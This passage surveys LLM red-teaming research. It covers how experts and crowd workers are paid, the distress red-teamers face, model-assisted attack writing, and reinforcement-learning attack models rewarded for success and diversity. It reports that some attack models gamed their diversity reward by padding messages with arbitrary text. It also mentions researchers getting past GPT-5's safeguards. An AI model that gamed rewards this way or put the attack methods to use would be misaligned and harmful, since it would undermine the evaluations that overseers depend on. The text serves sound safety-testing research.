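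Red-teaming in specialist subjects needs people who can recognise a harmful reply as well as provoke one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could judge simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, well enough, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team called in specialists for several operations because neither its own members nor a model could assess the risk. If specialists were paid only for successful attacks, they would have a reason to exaggerate, and the developer would need a second specialist to check their claims. Hourly pay removes that reason, although a second opinion is still useful.

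Hourly pay also allows for discoveries that nobody had defined as failures. OpenAI's external red-teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's own voice in spoken conversations without being asked. Others found that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text. OpenAI built new evaluations after both discoveries. A scheme that paid only for harmful replies might have paid nothing for either, because the first was a malfunction and the second an ability. Ahmad and colleagues explain that after each exercise OpenAI decides whether an example falls under an existing policy and, if not, whether to write a new one. A red-teamer paid only for successes has to guess that decision in advance.

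Some useful red-teaming doesn't involve prompting the model. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. They argue that AI red teaming relies too heavily on prompting and should also examine how the organisation builds a model and where people will use it, as military and computer-security red teams do. An expert could spend a day finding out that a hospital has nobody to check a chatbot's advice, which a count of successful attacks would not include.

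Hourly pay is less useful where failures are quick to find and easy to verify, such as mistakes in arithmetic. Patience adds little there, and the developer would have to pay for supervision it doesn't need, since it can easily check each answer.

### What developers report about their experts

OpenAI has used external red-teamers for its major models since DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. It chooses them to suit the model. For GPT-4 it prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, while for DALL-E 3 it looked more for experience of misinformation and biased images. Internal teams usually choose the initial areas to test, and the external experts then narrow or widen the list. OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, but for more structured testing it may specify the areas and the kinds of attacker to imagine.

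Anthropic reported in 2023 that it had spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who tested whether its model would give harmful biological information. That is about six hours a week in total. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools used on Anthropic's public products. They found that the most advanced models could sometimes produce accurate, useful and detailed knowledge at an expert level. Crowd workers without biological training could have obtained the same replies, but they couldn't have told accurate instructions from plausible but wrong ones.

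When Anthropic later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, its expert red-teamers came to mixed conclusions, although some saw improvements in the model's knowledge of certain aspects of making weapons. In a separate small study, people with access to a model did somewhat better at planning weapon-related tasks than people without one, but even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail. One expert's verdict is therefore a weak basis for deciding how dangerous a model is.

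Reports on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, give much larger numbers. More than 400 external testers and experts put in over 9,000 hours, according to the model's system card (the safety document OpenAI publishes with a model), as quoted by the news site CyberScoop. That is about 22 hours each. SC Media, another news site, gives about 5,000 hours, citing an OpenAI spokesperson. This figure may cover only some of the exercises, since the card's total covers all of them. SC Media also reports that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have got past GPT-5's safeguards. A developer can buy thousands of hours of testing without covering every category.

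More recent documents describe red teaming by both people and automated attackers. In April 2026, OpenAI reported targeted red teaming of GPT-5.5's biological and cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing by internal and external people, along with new rounds of attacks by OpenAI's own models. Its safety overview doesn't include how many hours the people worked or which failures they found that the attacking models had missed. This information would help other developers decide how much expert time to buy.

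OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped ChatGPT recognise distress and respond better, and that replies falling short of OpenAI's standards dropped by 65–80%. OpenAI describes the experts as helping to improve the model, so the result doesn't show what they would have found by red-teaming it.

Information about pay is much scarcer. Ahmad and colleagues recommend "fair compensation" but give neither rates nor hours. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team works inside Microsoft, don't discuss pay. Feffer and colleagues found that developers usually disclosed what they paid crowd workers but not what they spent on experts. They also found that none of the six exercises came with a full account of its costs. The hours that OpenAI and Anthropic report don't show that they paid by the hour, because the experts could have worked for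 a fixed fee or for nothing.

Experts may also take part for reasons other than the fee. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red-teamers with research or business interests gain an unfair advantage from seeing a model early. Someone who wants to write about a new model may explore it widely even if the pay is poor, or may spend the time on her own research question.

### Do experts find a wider range of failures than crowd workers?

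The best available comparison comes from the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared. Crowd workers tended to stay with easy risks and could leave more complex ones untested, whereas specialists and members of academic communities and AI firms chose different risks and explored them in more detail. Feffer and colleagues attribute these differences to how the organisers selected people and what resources they provided. Testing lasted six or seven months in two of the exercises.

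This pattern fits the case for hourly pay, but it can't isolate the effect of pay because the experts also knew more and had more time. Some worked with versions of the model that had no safeguards, so they could spend the whole session finding out what the model knew instead of getting past refusals. The organisers also tested different models and used different instructions. Since skill made a much bigger difference than the bonus in the novelty experiments, choosing capable people might account for most of the experts' advantage.

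In its 2022 exercise, Anthropic paid Upwork freelancers by the hour and Mechanical Turk workers per set of conversations. But the two groups came from different platforms, so a difference in their results could come from the workers rather than the pay. STAR paid everyone for their time to remove any reason to rush, so it has no group paid another way for comparison.

Feffer and colleagues note that none of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and more time and resources. They think such a crowd might explore more varied risks because it would have less reason to go for easy failures, though specialists would still have to assess the results. If these crowd workers covered as many categories as experts, the developer could reserve experts for judging the results.

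A randomised test like the one suggested for success-only pay would need four groups to separate the effect of skill from the effect of pay: experts on hourly pay, experts on success-only pay, and crowd workers on each. None of the programmes described here ran such a test. The organisers should also keep average earnings similar across the groups, because a better-paid group might try harder.

Experts can also narrow a collection. A biosecurity specialist will look for biological risks, and ten of them will produce a deep collection with no fraud or harassment in it. Feffer and colleagues warn that the choice of experts can itself introduce bias. The breadth of an expert programme depends largely on which specialists the developer hires, and the developer needs a list of harm categories to choose them, just as it does to set quotas.

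### Rushing, distress and the right to stop

The most immediate benefit of hourly pay for red-teamers is that they don't have to hurry, unlike the crowd workers who used templates in Anthropic's exercise. In the roughly 3% of attacks from that exercise that Ganguli and colleagues sorted by type, child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were among the less common subjects. Red-teamers paid by the hour wouldn't lose money by spending longer on these subjects, but the work would be just as distressing.

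According to *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), red-teamers play roles and create harmful material together with the model, document how harmful it is, and start again. This brings different psychological risks from those faced by content moderators, who review material that others have made. Ahmad and colleagues add that having to think like an attacker can harm people and lower their productivity, and they are especially concerned about members of marginalised groups. For example, a woman hired to test for sexist abuse may spend her working day provoking abuse of women.

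Much of the evidence about long-term harm comes from other occupations. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red-teamers with content moderators, emergency responders, journalists and police investigators. Prolonged exposure to disturbing material may lead to lasting mental health symptoms, changes in personal beliefs, physical illness and substance abuse. DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, includes repeated exposure at work among its criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, and content moderators have relied on this in lawsuits against their employers. The comparison has some direct support, since a study found that red-teamers, moderators and data labellers working for AI developers face similar psychological difficulties.

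Microsoft's team says that red-teamers need a way to disengage and resources to support their mental health. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support and informed consent alongside fair pay. The payment method determines how much money red-teamers lose if they use a right to stop. Under success-only pay, a red-teamer who abandons a distressing conversation after 40 minutes earns nothing for it. On hourly pay, she is paid for those 40 minutes but loses her pay for the rest of the shift unless the developer covers it or offers her a different subject.

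Hourly pay can also increase red-teamers' exposure to disturbing material. Success-only pay drives people away from categories where failures are rare, but a developer paying by the hour can have someone work on one for days. If a failure takes 5 hours to find, finding twenty takes about 100 hours on the same disturbing subject. Most major online platforms now limit moderators' exposure to the worst material, and a developer could do the same by capping each person's hours in a category and rotating people between subjects.

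Outsiders can rarely check whether developers do any of this. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* notes that non-disclosure agreements often hide the practice, and that in 2024 few if any researchers in its field had studied red-teaming. A developer can keep attacks confidential and still let red-teamers discuss their pay, hours and working conditions.

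## What happens when a model helps people write the attacks?

Hourly pay gives red-teamers time to look for rare failures, but the search is still slow and tiring. A developer can shorten the search by having a language model do part of the writing. The effect on breadth depends on which part the model does.

Most of the controlled evidence comes from 2021 and 2022, when the assisting models were much weaker than those of 2026. Several studies used tasks unrelated to harm, such as writing questions about Wikipedia passages.

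### The model suggests and the person edits

In *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers on Mechanical Turk wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and marked the answer to each one. In the adversarial versions of the task, workers could see how a question-answering model responded, and earned a bonus for each valid question it got wrong. An assisting model suggested a question whenever a worker asked for one, and the worker could accept, edit or ignore it.

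The researchers randomly assigned workers to 20 versions of the task and collected 2,000 valid questions in each. Two versions had no assistant. The other 18 differed in which questions the assistant had learned from, how the software chose a suggestion, and whether the assistant also suggested the answer. Three other workers checked each question to exclude confusing ones with no right answer.

The table shows the two versions without an assistant and two of the best versions with an assistant. In both assisted versions, the software picked the suggestions that the target model answered worst.

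| Version | Median time per question | Questions that fooled the model | Time per question that fooled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant, no bonus | 57 seconds | 0.6% | 192 minutes |
| No assistant, bonus | 62 seconds | 1.9% | 81 minutes |
| Bonus, suggested questions | 64 seconds | 6.3% | 21 minutes |
| Bonus, suggested questions and answers | 44 seconds | 9.5% | 11 minutes |

When an assistant suggested questions, people didn't work faster, but each question was more than three times as likely to fool the model. People worked faster only when the assistant also suggested the answer. With the best version of the assistant, they found questions that fooled the model about seven times as fast, so if a developer sets a price per success before introducing an assistant, that price will soon be far too high.

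The questions differed in how useful they were for training. Bartolo and colleagues trained a new question-answering model on each set of 2,000 questions and scored its answers from 0 to 100 on five tests. Questions written with the fastest form of assistance led to better scores than unassisted adversarial questions on the two hardest tests (30.3 against 26.9 on one of them) and worse scores on the other three. On the test that covered the widest range of subjects, the unassisted questions led to a score of 58.8. None of the 18 assisted sets matched that, though the closest was 0.4 points behind. All 18 were compared with the same unassisted set, so the pattern could arise because that set was unusually good.

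The paper treats the share of questions that fool the model as an indicator of diversity. This is a weak indicator, since a hundred questions can all fool a model for the same reason.

### The model writes and people filter

*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) left nearly all the writing to a model, because crowd workers tend to fall back on a few habits when they write examples. Each example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The work started from MultiNLI, an existing set of about 393,000 such pairs.

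A program picked pairs that a trained model had found ambiguous and grouped each with four similar pairs with the same label. GPT-3 then wrote new pairs in the same pattern. The program threw out copies and kept the half that seemed most ambiguous. Two crowd workers labelled each of the remaining 118,724 pairs and could correct or discard it.

This left 107,885 pairs, of which only 3.5% contained a human revision. Workers tried to improve a larger share, but the researchers kept a revision only if both workers had made one. A model trained on the new set did better on all eight outside tests than one trained on MultiNLI, which is about four times as large. On a test for reliance on shared words, accuracy rose from 78% to 89%.

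The new set also had fewer of the old shortcuts. A classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and so should have been guessing, chose the correct label out of three 41.6% of the time, compared with 49.6% on a same-sized sample of MultiNLI. But the set also had new shortcuts, which Liu and colleagues suspect GPT-3 introduced. Words such as "second" and "was" tended to appear with particular labels for no obvious reason.

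More editing by people might not have helped. In pilots, workers with more freedom to revise often brought back the old habits, so the researchers asked for minimal changes.

GPT-3 also produced too few contradictions. Workers received equal numbers of pairs for each intended label, but only 15% of the final set were contradictions. Even if all of those came from pairs generated as contradictions, about six in ten such attempts had failed. The researchers think GPT-3 had trouble reproducing contradictions because it was trained mostly on coherent text. They discovered the shortfall only because people labelled the pairs without relying on the intended label. A developer that files each drafted attack under the harm category it requested would miss this kind of shortfall.

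The project's workers had to discard anything that might offend. That rule makes sense for sentence pairs, but it would have to change for red teaming because it would remove much of what the exercise is meant to collect.

### A tool marks the words that matter and the person rewrites

In the third arrangement, the person stays in control of the text. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a classifier that would block any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. They hired contractors to write injuries that the classifier would label safe.

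Their tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's rating. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the rating. The contractor chose one or typed something else. They also had to judge whether the passage still described an injury.

| Target | Average time per success without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
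| Original classifier | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| Classifier trained on earlier attacks | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and they don't overlap in either row. The tool cut the time needed by about 35% against the original classifier and about 41% against the stronger one. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without it.

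The experiment measured time but not variety. Someone who starts from an existing passage and swaps words will probably end up with a similar story, so a tool like this may produce many variations on a few situations. Ziegler and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the target, partway through the collection, with a classifier trained on the attacks found so far. In the unassisted round, they did this specifically to make the attacks more diverse. Once the target has learned to catch an attack, repeating it no longer works. A developer that pays per success could do the same, although success rates from before and after the change would not be comparable.

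The project also had GPT-3 paraphrase successful attacks automatically. Software kept only the paraphrases that the classifier passed as safe, collecting 5 to 10 for each original. When people checked the paraphrases in the training set, they judged only 21% to contain an injury, compared with 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites. A paraphrase can pass either because it fools the classifier or because it no longer contains an injury. Counting every paraphrase that passed as a success would have overstated the number of successes almost fivefold.

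### Drafts from lists of topics, regions and uses

Model assistance can also be combined with assigned categories. In *AART*, a method from Google Research (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023), people defined the dimensions of a test and a model filled in the details. For an imaginary writing tool with users around the world, the model listed dangerous activities, kinds of text (such as a press release or a comedy routine) and regions. It then drafted messages from a parameterised instruction filled in with entries from the three lists.

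The researchers searched the 3,269 resulting messages for keywords from each list, and did the same for older collections, including Anthropic's from 2022.

| Share of messages with a keyword for | AART | Anthropic, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous activity | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| A kind of text | 14.8% | 0.6% |
| A region | 41.0% | 1.6% |

The comparison favours *AART* because the keywords describe what its designers set out to cover, and Anthropic's red-teamers were not asked to cover the same things. It shows that an old collection can be a poor test for a new product, but not that the model was more inventive than people. It also counts mentions, and a message can mention a region without making any model fail.

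Coverage was uneven within the model's own lists. Five regions accounted for 53.4% of all mentions of regions, and one of them was Micronesia, because the model's list put it alongside Europe, Africa and Asia. Thirteen kinds of text appeared in only one message each. Poems, legal documents and memos were on the list but didn't turn up in the keyword search, although the search would have missed a message that asked for a "poem" in the singular.

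In real use, people would prune the lists and set the number of messages for each entry before the model wrote anything. Radharapu and colleagues deliberately skipped this step in their demonstration. They used the lists unedited, picked kinds of text and regions at random, and gave the model some freedom to choose those that suited the activity. A developer could avoid much of the unevenness by using the shuffled list described earlier, which contains every combination the same number of times.

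A manual check of 120 messages was more encouraging. The researchers judged 92.5% of them useful for testing, and 96.7% referred to the intended region, often through a local detail that the keyword search had missed. The method also reduces the amount of distressing material people have to write, although someone still has to read the results.

### Do people with the same assistant write the same things?

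If 100 red-teamers each pick one idea at random from 200, they will come up with about 79 different ideas. If they all take their ideas from an assistant that keeps suggesting the same 20, they will have at most 20. Each red-teamer might prefer the assistant's idea to her own, and none of them could tell from her own work that the group had produced fewer different ideas.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported from an experiment on creative writing that ideas from a model made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group more alike. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that a model's suggestions pushed writing towards Western styles. That shift matters for red-teaming exercises like Singapore's, which depend on participants' knowledge of local language and culture.

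In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether pay can counteract the effect. In one experiment, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people wrote a product pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. The researchers randomly gave half of the participants a chat assistant based on GPT-5 mini, which they had to use at least once.

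They also randomly varied the bonus. They told half the participants that only the most original submissions, at most the top 25%, would earn one. The others could earn a bonus by meeting a standard of technical quality, with no limit on the number of winners. Because only the originality group had to compete, competition could explain some of the difference between the groups. The researchers later paid everyone the same bonus, but participants didn't know this while they were writing.

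For each text, Jo and Raghavan calculated its average similarity to all the other texts in the same group. They did this with seven embedding models and four measures of shared wording, because no single measure captures variety. The embedding measures gave these results:

- Texts written with the assistant were significantly more alike than texts written without it in 19 of 28 comparisons.
- Among people with the assistant, the originality bonus made the product pitches significantly more varied on six of the seven measures. The effect on stories mostly went the same way but could have been chance.
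- Among people without the assistant, the bonus made the pitches more varied on three of the seven measures and had little effect on the stories.
- Even with the originality bonus, people with the assistant wrote less varied texts than people working alone.

The assistant's first full drafts were about 43% more similar to one another than the final texts on the embedding measures. Most participants asked for at least one full draft (91% for stories and 83% for pitches) and then changed it, so editing restored much of the variety. In the *WANLI* pilots, editing had instead brought back old habits. This may be because *WANLI* workers corrected one short item after another, while these participants each wrote a single text that they wanted to stand out.

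People who competed on originality kept less of the assistant's text. In a typical pitch, 67% of the three-word sequences came from the assistant, against 87% in the quality group. In the story experiment, the originality group spent up to 50% longer writing their requests, with little benefit. Most of the extra variety seems to have come from their own edits. People who kept little of the assistant's text wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone, but they chose how much to keep, so they may have been more independent writers to begin with. Participants with more experience of AI tools kept more of the assistant's text.

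The originality bonus slightly lowered technical quality, as rated by another model. But pitches written under the bonus were still more varied than other pitches with the same quality score, so worse writing doesn't explain the gain in variety.

This looks more hopeful than the red-teaming experiments in which a novelty bonus failed. One explanation is that these writers could read the assistant's draft, recognise that others would get something similar, and move away from it, while Walter's participants saw only a score. The writers also didn't have to make a model fail while trying to be original. An originality bonus may be more useful for red-teamers who share an assistant than for those who work alone, but nobody has tested this on attacks.

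A developer can watch for the problem without changing the pay by logging the assistant's suggestions and calculating how much of each submission comes from them, as Jo and Raghavan did. The software can also track which suggestions it has already given and offer different ones to the next person.

### Tools that suggest a persona

Some recent tools give red-teamers something other than a finished draft to start from. *PersonaTeaming* began in 2025 as an automated method for rewriting test messages from the viewpoint of an invented person, or persona. Its 2026 version added an interface in which a red-teamer describes a persona, the software rewrites a test message to fit it, and the red-teamer edits the result. The software also suggests further changes.

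Eleven people who test AI models for a living tried writing attacks with a model's help. They first worked by hand for about 10 minutes, then for another 10 with a tool that offered fixed harm categories and styles of attack, and finally for about 30 with personas. All said the personas led to messages they wouldn't have thought of, even though they had written the personas themselves. Several valued the suggestions mainly for getting them unstuck and didn't follow them closely.

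These are impressions, and the study can't show that the tool made the collection broader. Everyone used the methods in the same order, so practice could have improved the results of the last session, or fatigue could have worsened them. The researchers recruited the participants through their own contacts.

Participants who edited the rewritten messages more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). With 11 people, one unusual participant can change these correlations a lot, and the paper reports no successes for one participant in one passage but a successful attack by the same person in another. If the pattern holds, a red-teamer paid only for successes would do best to polish one promising draft, even though trying another persona would add more variety to the collection.

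Red-teamers also held back more in what they asked when they wrote a persona as "I" than when they wrote about an invented character. Ten of the 11 wrote at least one persona about themselves, usually with hobbies and background, while the invented characters typically had professional skills. An organiser that wants severe attacks could ask for invented characters, which might also spare red-teamers some distress. The researchers warn that this could make the messages less like what real users write.

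Variety was measured only in the automated part of the work, using the easily changed word-overlap score described earlier (a higher score means fewer shared words). The score was 0.592 without personas. It fell to 0.580 or 0.553, depending on the persona, when every message used one fixed expert persona, but rose to 0.632 for experts and 0.670 for ordinary users when the software kept generating new personas. This fits the worry about shared assistants, since the messages varied less when they all had the same starting point and more when it kept changing.

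### When the assistant refuses

Developers train commercial models to refuse requests for harmful content, and a red-teamer's request for a draft attack can look like one. Models are likely to refuse most often when the harm is most serious, so an assistant may be least useful for the harms where the developer most needs examples.

Suppose a developer asks an assistant model for 60 draft attacks in each category, and the assistant refuses 5% of the requests about harassment and 80% of those about weapons. The developer gets 57 drafts on harassment and 12 on weapons. If the target model has a weakness that appears in 5% of attempts, the chance of missing it is about 5% with 57 attempts and 54% with 12. A report that lists only the attacks sent would show few failures on weapons, and a reader might conclude that the model is safe on weapons.

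Refusals also affect pay. If an attack takes 4 minutes with a model's draft and 12 minutes without one, a developer that pays per attack gives red-teamers a reason to avoid the categories the model refuses to draft, even if it pays for failed attempts too.

Drafts that are milder than requested are harder to notice than refusals. An assistant asked for a threatening message may write a rude one instead, so the category looks full but contains nothing severe. *WANLI* measured a similar mismatch between requests for contradictions and the resulting drafts, although the cause there was probably difficulty and not a safeguard. Reviewers who label the harm independently can catch milder drafts if they also rate severity.

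A developer should therefore record requests, refusals and accepted drafts for each category, and assign people to write unaided wherever the drafts fall short. It could also use an assistant with weaker safeguards, but then it has to control access to it, since outside red-teamers would have a tool that writes harmful material on request.

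## Can attack models rewarded for diversity replace paid writers?

A developer can also train an attack model instead of using human writers. An attack model is a language model whose only task is to write messages that make a target model fail. The training uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Rewarding only success is equivalent to success-only pay, so experiments with attack models can directly record how breadth changes under that incentive, which the research on paid people has not done.

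### How a reward trains an attack model

Training runs in a loop. The attack model receives a harmful request from a list and writes several messages meant to make the target comply. The target answers each one, and a judge model marks each answer as a success or failure. Training then updates the attack model so that it is more likely to write the successful messages and others like them.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) used groups of 16 messages for each request. Each success earned a reward of 1 and each failure 0. To get each message's weight, the software subtracted the group's average from its reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of the 16 messages succeed, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each success gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every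 weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

Suppose an attack model uses two approaches equally often, and one succeeds in 30% of attempts and the other in 20%. As a simplification, let each update change an approach's share of attempts in proportion to its success rate, regardless of whether the successful attacks resemble each other. The better approach then makes up 88% of attempts after five updates and 98% after ten. By then the attack model has almost stopped trying the weaker approach, even though it would still succeed in 20% of attempts.

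### How fast the attacks narrowed

Microsoft researchers reported earlier in 2026 that attack models produce a narrower range of attacks when they train alongside a target that learns to resist them. Tava tried to reproduce this with public models, using Qwen2.5-14B as the attack model and the smaller Phi-4-mini as the target. Each of three runs had 12 rounds. Each round updated the attack model twice and the target once, so the target learned to refuse some of the attacks that had just worked.

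After every update, the attack model wrote eight messages for each of 26 requests it hadn't trained on. Tava averaged the embedding distances between messages written for the same request and divided by the same average for the untrained model. A ratio of 0.75 means the average distance has fallen by a quarter. Before training began, Tava decided to count a run as narrowed only if the ratio's whole 95% confidence interval lay below 0.75 and the attacks had become more successful.

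| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity kept after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| After 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| After 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Requests where the first message succeeded, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at the last check. In two of them, diversity rose at first, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two, so a developer that checked only at the start would have thought the attack model was becoming more inventive.

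Near-duplicates rose from 0–5% of messages to 13–21%, so most messages were still not copies of one another. The change was clearer in the kind of attack. Software sorted the successes into seven families, and one family's share rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. In the third run, however, the spread fell just as far as in the other runs even though four families each still had at least 17% of the successes at the end, so a count of families would not have shown that loss.

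Part of the decline comes from the messages growing to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, because longer messages have embeddings that lie closer together. When Tava compared only messages of similar length, the final ratios were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided when to stop after looking at interim results, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. The requests came from a fixed list, so the experiment could show narrowing only within each request. Unlike a person paid only for successes, the attack model could not abandon a harm category.

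### What slowed the narrowing

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause by changing one part of the loop at a time. One run repeated the earlier set-up, another kept the target fixed, and a third halved the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the attack model. The success rates below are for attacks on the original, untrained target.

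| | Target updated | Target fixed | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity kept after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Diversity kept after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First update with the ratio below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attack success rate after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attack success rate after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Updating the target delayed the narrowing by about six updates but didn't prevent it. If the result carries over to people, an organiser that replaces its target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, would have to keep doing so and would still only delay the narrowing.

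After 12 updates, the attack model trained at half the learning rate had kept all its diversity but had learned very little. When Tava compared the runs at points where between 40% and 50% of attacks succeeded, diversity was highest with an updated target, at 0.93, compared with 0.75 with half the learning rate and 0.68 with a fixed target. Each of these averages covers only one to four checkpoints.

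Chance could also explain some of the differences, because each set-up was run only once. Two runs had identical settings until the first update of the target, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16 at that point.

The evidence suggests that the reward causes the loss of variety. In the three earlier runs, successful messages were less varied than all the messages for the same requests after each of the 72 updates, including the first. A new message also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often if the most similar message from the previous update had succeeded. An attack model rewarded for success therefore drifts towards a narrower group of messages at every step. By the last four updates with an updated target, 83% to 88% of messages began with the same four words.

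A measure of shared three-word sequences did not detect any of this. It stayed within 4% of its starting value throughout because the messages shared little wording beyond their openings. Tava suggests changing the reward to favor differences between attacks, but did not test this.

### Rewarding difference as well as success

Other researchers had already tried such rewards. Their best-known results, from 2024, are out of date because the models they attacked are several generations old, but the designs are still in use.

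Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds bonuses to the attack model's reward for messages that differ from earlier ones in meaning and wording, and subtracts a penalty for gibberish. The reward is a weighted sum, so a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied the parts instead. Their attack model made five attempts at each goal. For every attempt after the first, the reward was

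R = S × D × L

where S is the judge's success score, D is one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt in the sequence, and L is a factor that falls as the message gets longer. The invented scores below show how the product differs from a sum with equal weights, leaving length aside.

| Attempt | Success | Difference | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known success | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
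| New, and fails | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00 |
| Fairly new, and half works | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Adding the scores for success and novelty gives the highest reward to the repeated attack, and almost as high a reward to the message that does nothing. Multiplying the scores gives the highest reward to the attempt that has some success and some novelty.

Beutel and colleagues also had a language model turn old human attacks into thousands of separate goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. On the first attempt, the attack model received a higher reward for staying close to an example written for its goal. The target was GPT-4 Turbo. The diversity score below is higher for more varied attacks.

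| Training | Diversity score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only an example in the instructions | 0.24 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 96% |
| Curiosity-driven reward | 0.08 | 69% |
| Separate goals, one attempt each | 0.11 | 89% |
| Separate goals, five attempts, reward for difference | 0.15 | 86% |
| The same, counting only differences of style | 0.14 | 79% |

Raising diversity from 0.02 to 0.15 lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. Counting only style raised a separate measure of stylistic variety from 0.38 to 0.48 and lowered the success rate by another seven points. Results varied a lot between training runs, most of all for the curiosity-driven reward.

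The assigned goals had less effect than it appears from the table. The attack models with five attempts achieved their goal only 3% of the time, and the model with one attempt did so 15% of the time. The models mostly learned to provoke whatever a general moderation system would flag.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, first released in 2024, tried something close to the quality floor that Walter recommends for people. They argue that an attack with a harm score of 0.96 is hardly more useful than one with 0.83. They therefore reward their attack model for novelty and require only that its average harm score meet a threshold. If the average falls below the threshold, the software increases the weight on harm until the average recovers.

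At a success rate of about 87%, the average distance between successful attacks was 0.378, compared with 0.360 for the curiosity-driven reward and 0.031 when only success was rewarded. Lowering the threshold until only 49% of attacks succeeded raised the distance to 0.402, so most of the gain in diversity was possible at a high success rate, and the small remainder required a much lower one. The attack model and its target were both versions of GPT-2, a very weak model even then. The threshold also applied to an average, whereas a threshold for paid writers would apply to each submission.

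### Filling a grid

Another approach divides possible attacks into a grid, as organisers do with quotas. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) has one cell for each combination of risk category and attack style. A language model rewrites existing messages to suit other cells, and the method keeps the best message for each cell. This improves a collection of messages without training an attack model.

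*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* combines the grid with training, using 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles to make 154 cells. Four attack models divide the styles among them, and every 400 training steps the software reassigns each style according to which model produces it most. In each step, an attack model receives a cell and writes a message for it. The reward multiplies the judge's confidence that the reply is harmful by the probabilities that the reply falls in the assigned category and that the message has the assigned style. An attack that works but belongs in another cell therefore receives little reward, which closes the loophole in the earlier method with separate goals.

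The table shows the share of the 154 cells that each method filled on three target models.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting collection of messages | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Attack model rewarded for success only | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Strongest earlier attack model | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | 96% | 98% | 98% |

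A filled cell doesn't always hold a successful attack, because the calculation has no minimum score. The study also reports the judge's confidence summed over all cells. Dividing that sum by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.12 for the starting collection on Gemma, so most of those messages probably didn't work. For the trained attack models on the grid, the averages are 0.69, 0.62 and 0.86 on the three targets. For an attack model rewarded only for success, they are 0.72, 0.72 and 0.78. The extra coverage thus came with lower average confidence on two targets and higher on the third. These figures describe the best message found for each cell, so they don't show how many attempts failed.

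The judge that labelled styles during training also helped to score the results. To check whether this affected the scores, the researchers had another model relabel the styles. The summed scores fell by 2% to 10%, but the method still scored highest. Nobody checked the labels by hand.

### How attack models exploit a diversity reward

Beutel and colleagues found that their attack model could look more diverse by adding arbitrary text to its messages, so they included a length factor in their formula. They scaled it from 0.5 to 1 to keep the reward from getting too close to zero, which means the longest messages lose at most half their reward. A penalty on this scale reduces the gain from padding but doesn't always eliminate it. For example, if padding raises the difference score of a successful message from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward still rises from 0.20 to 0.25 at the maximum penalty.

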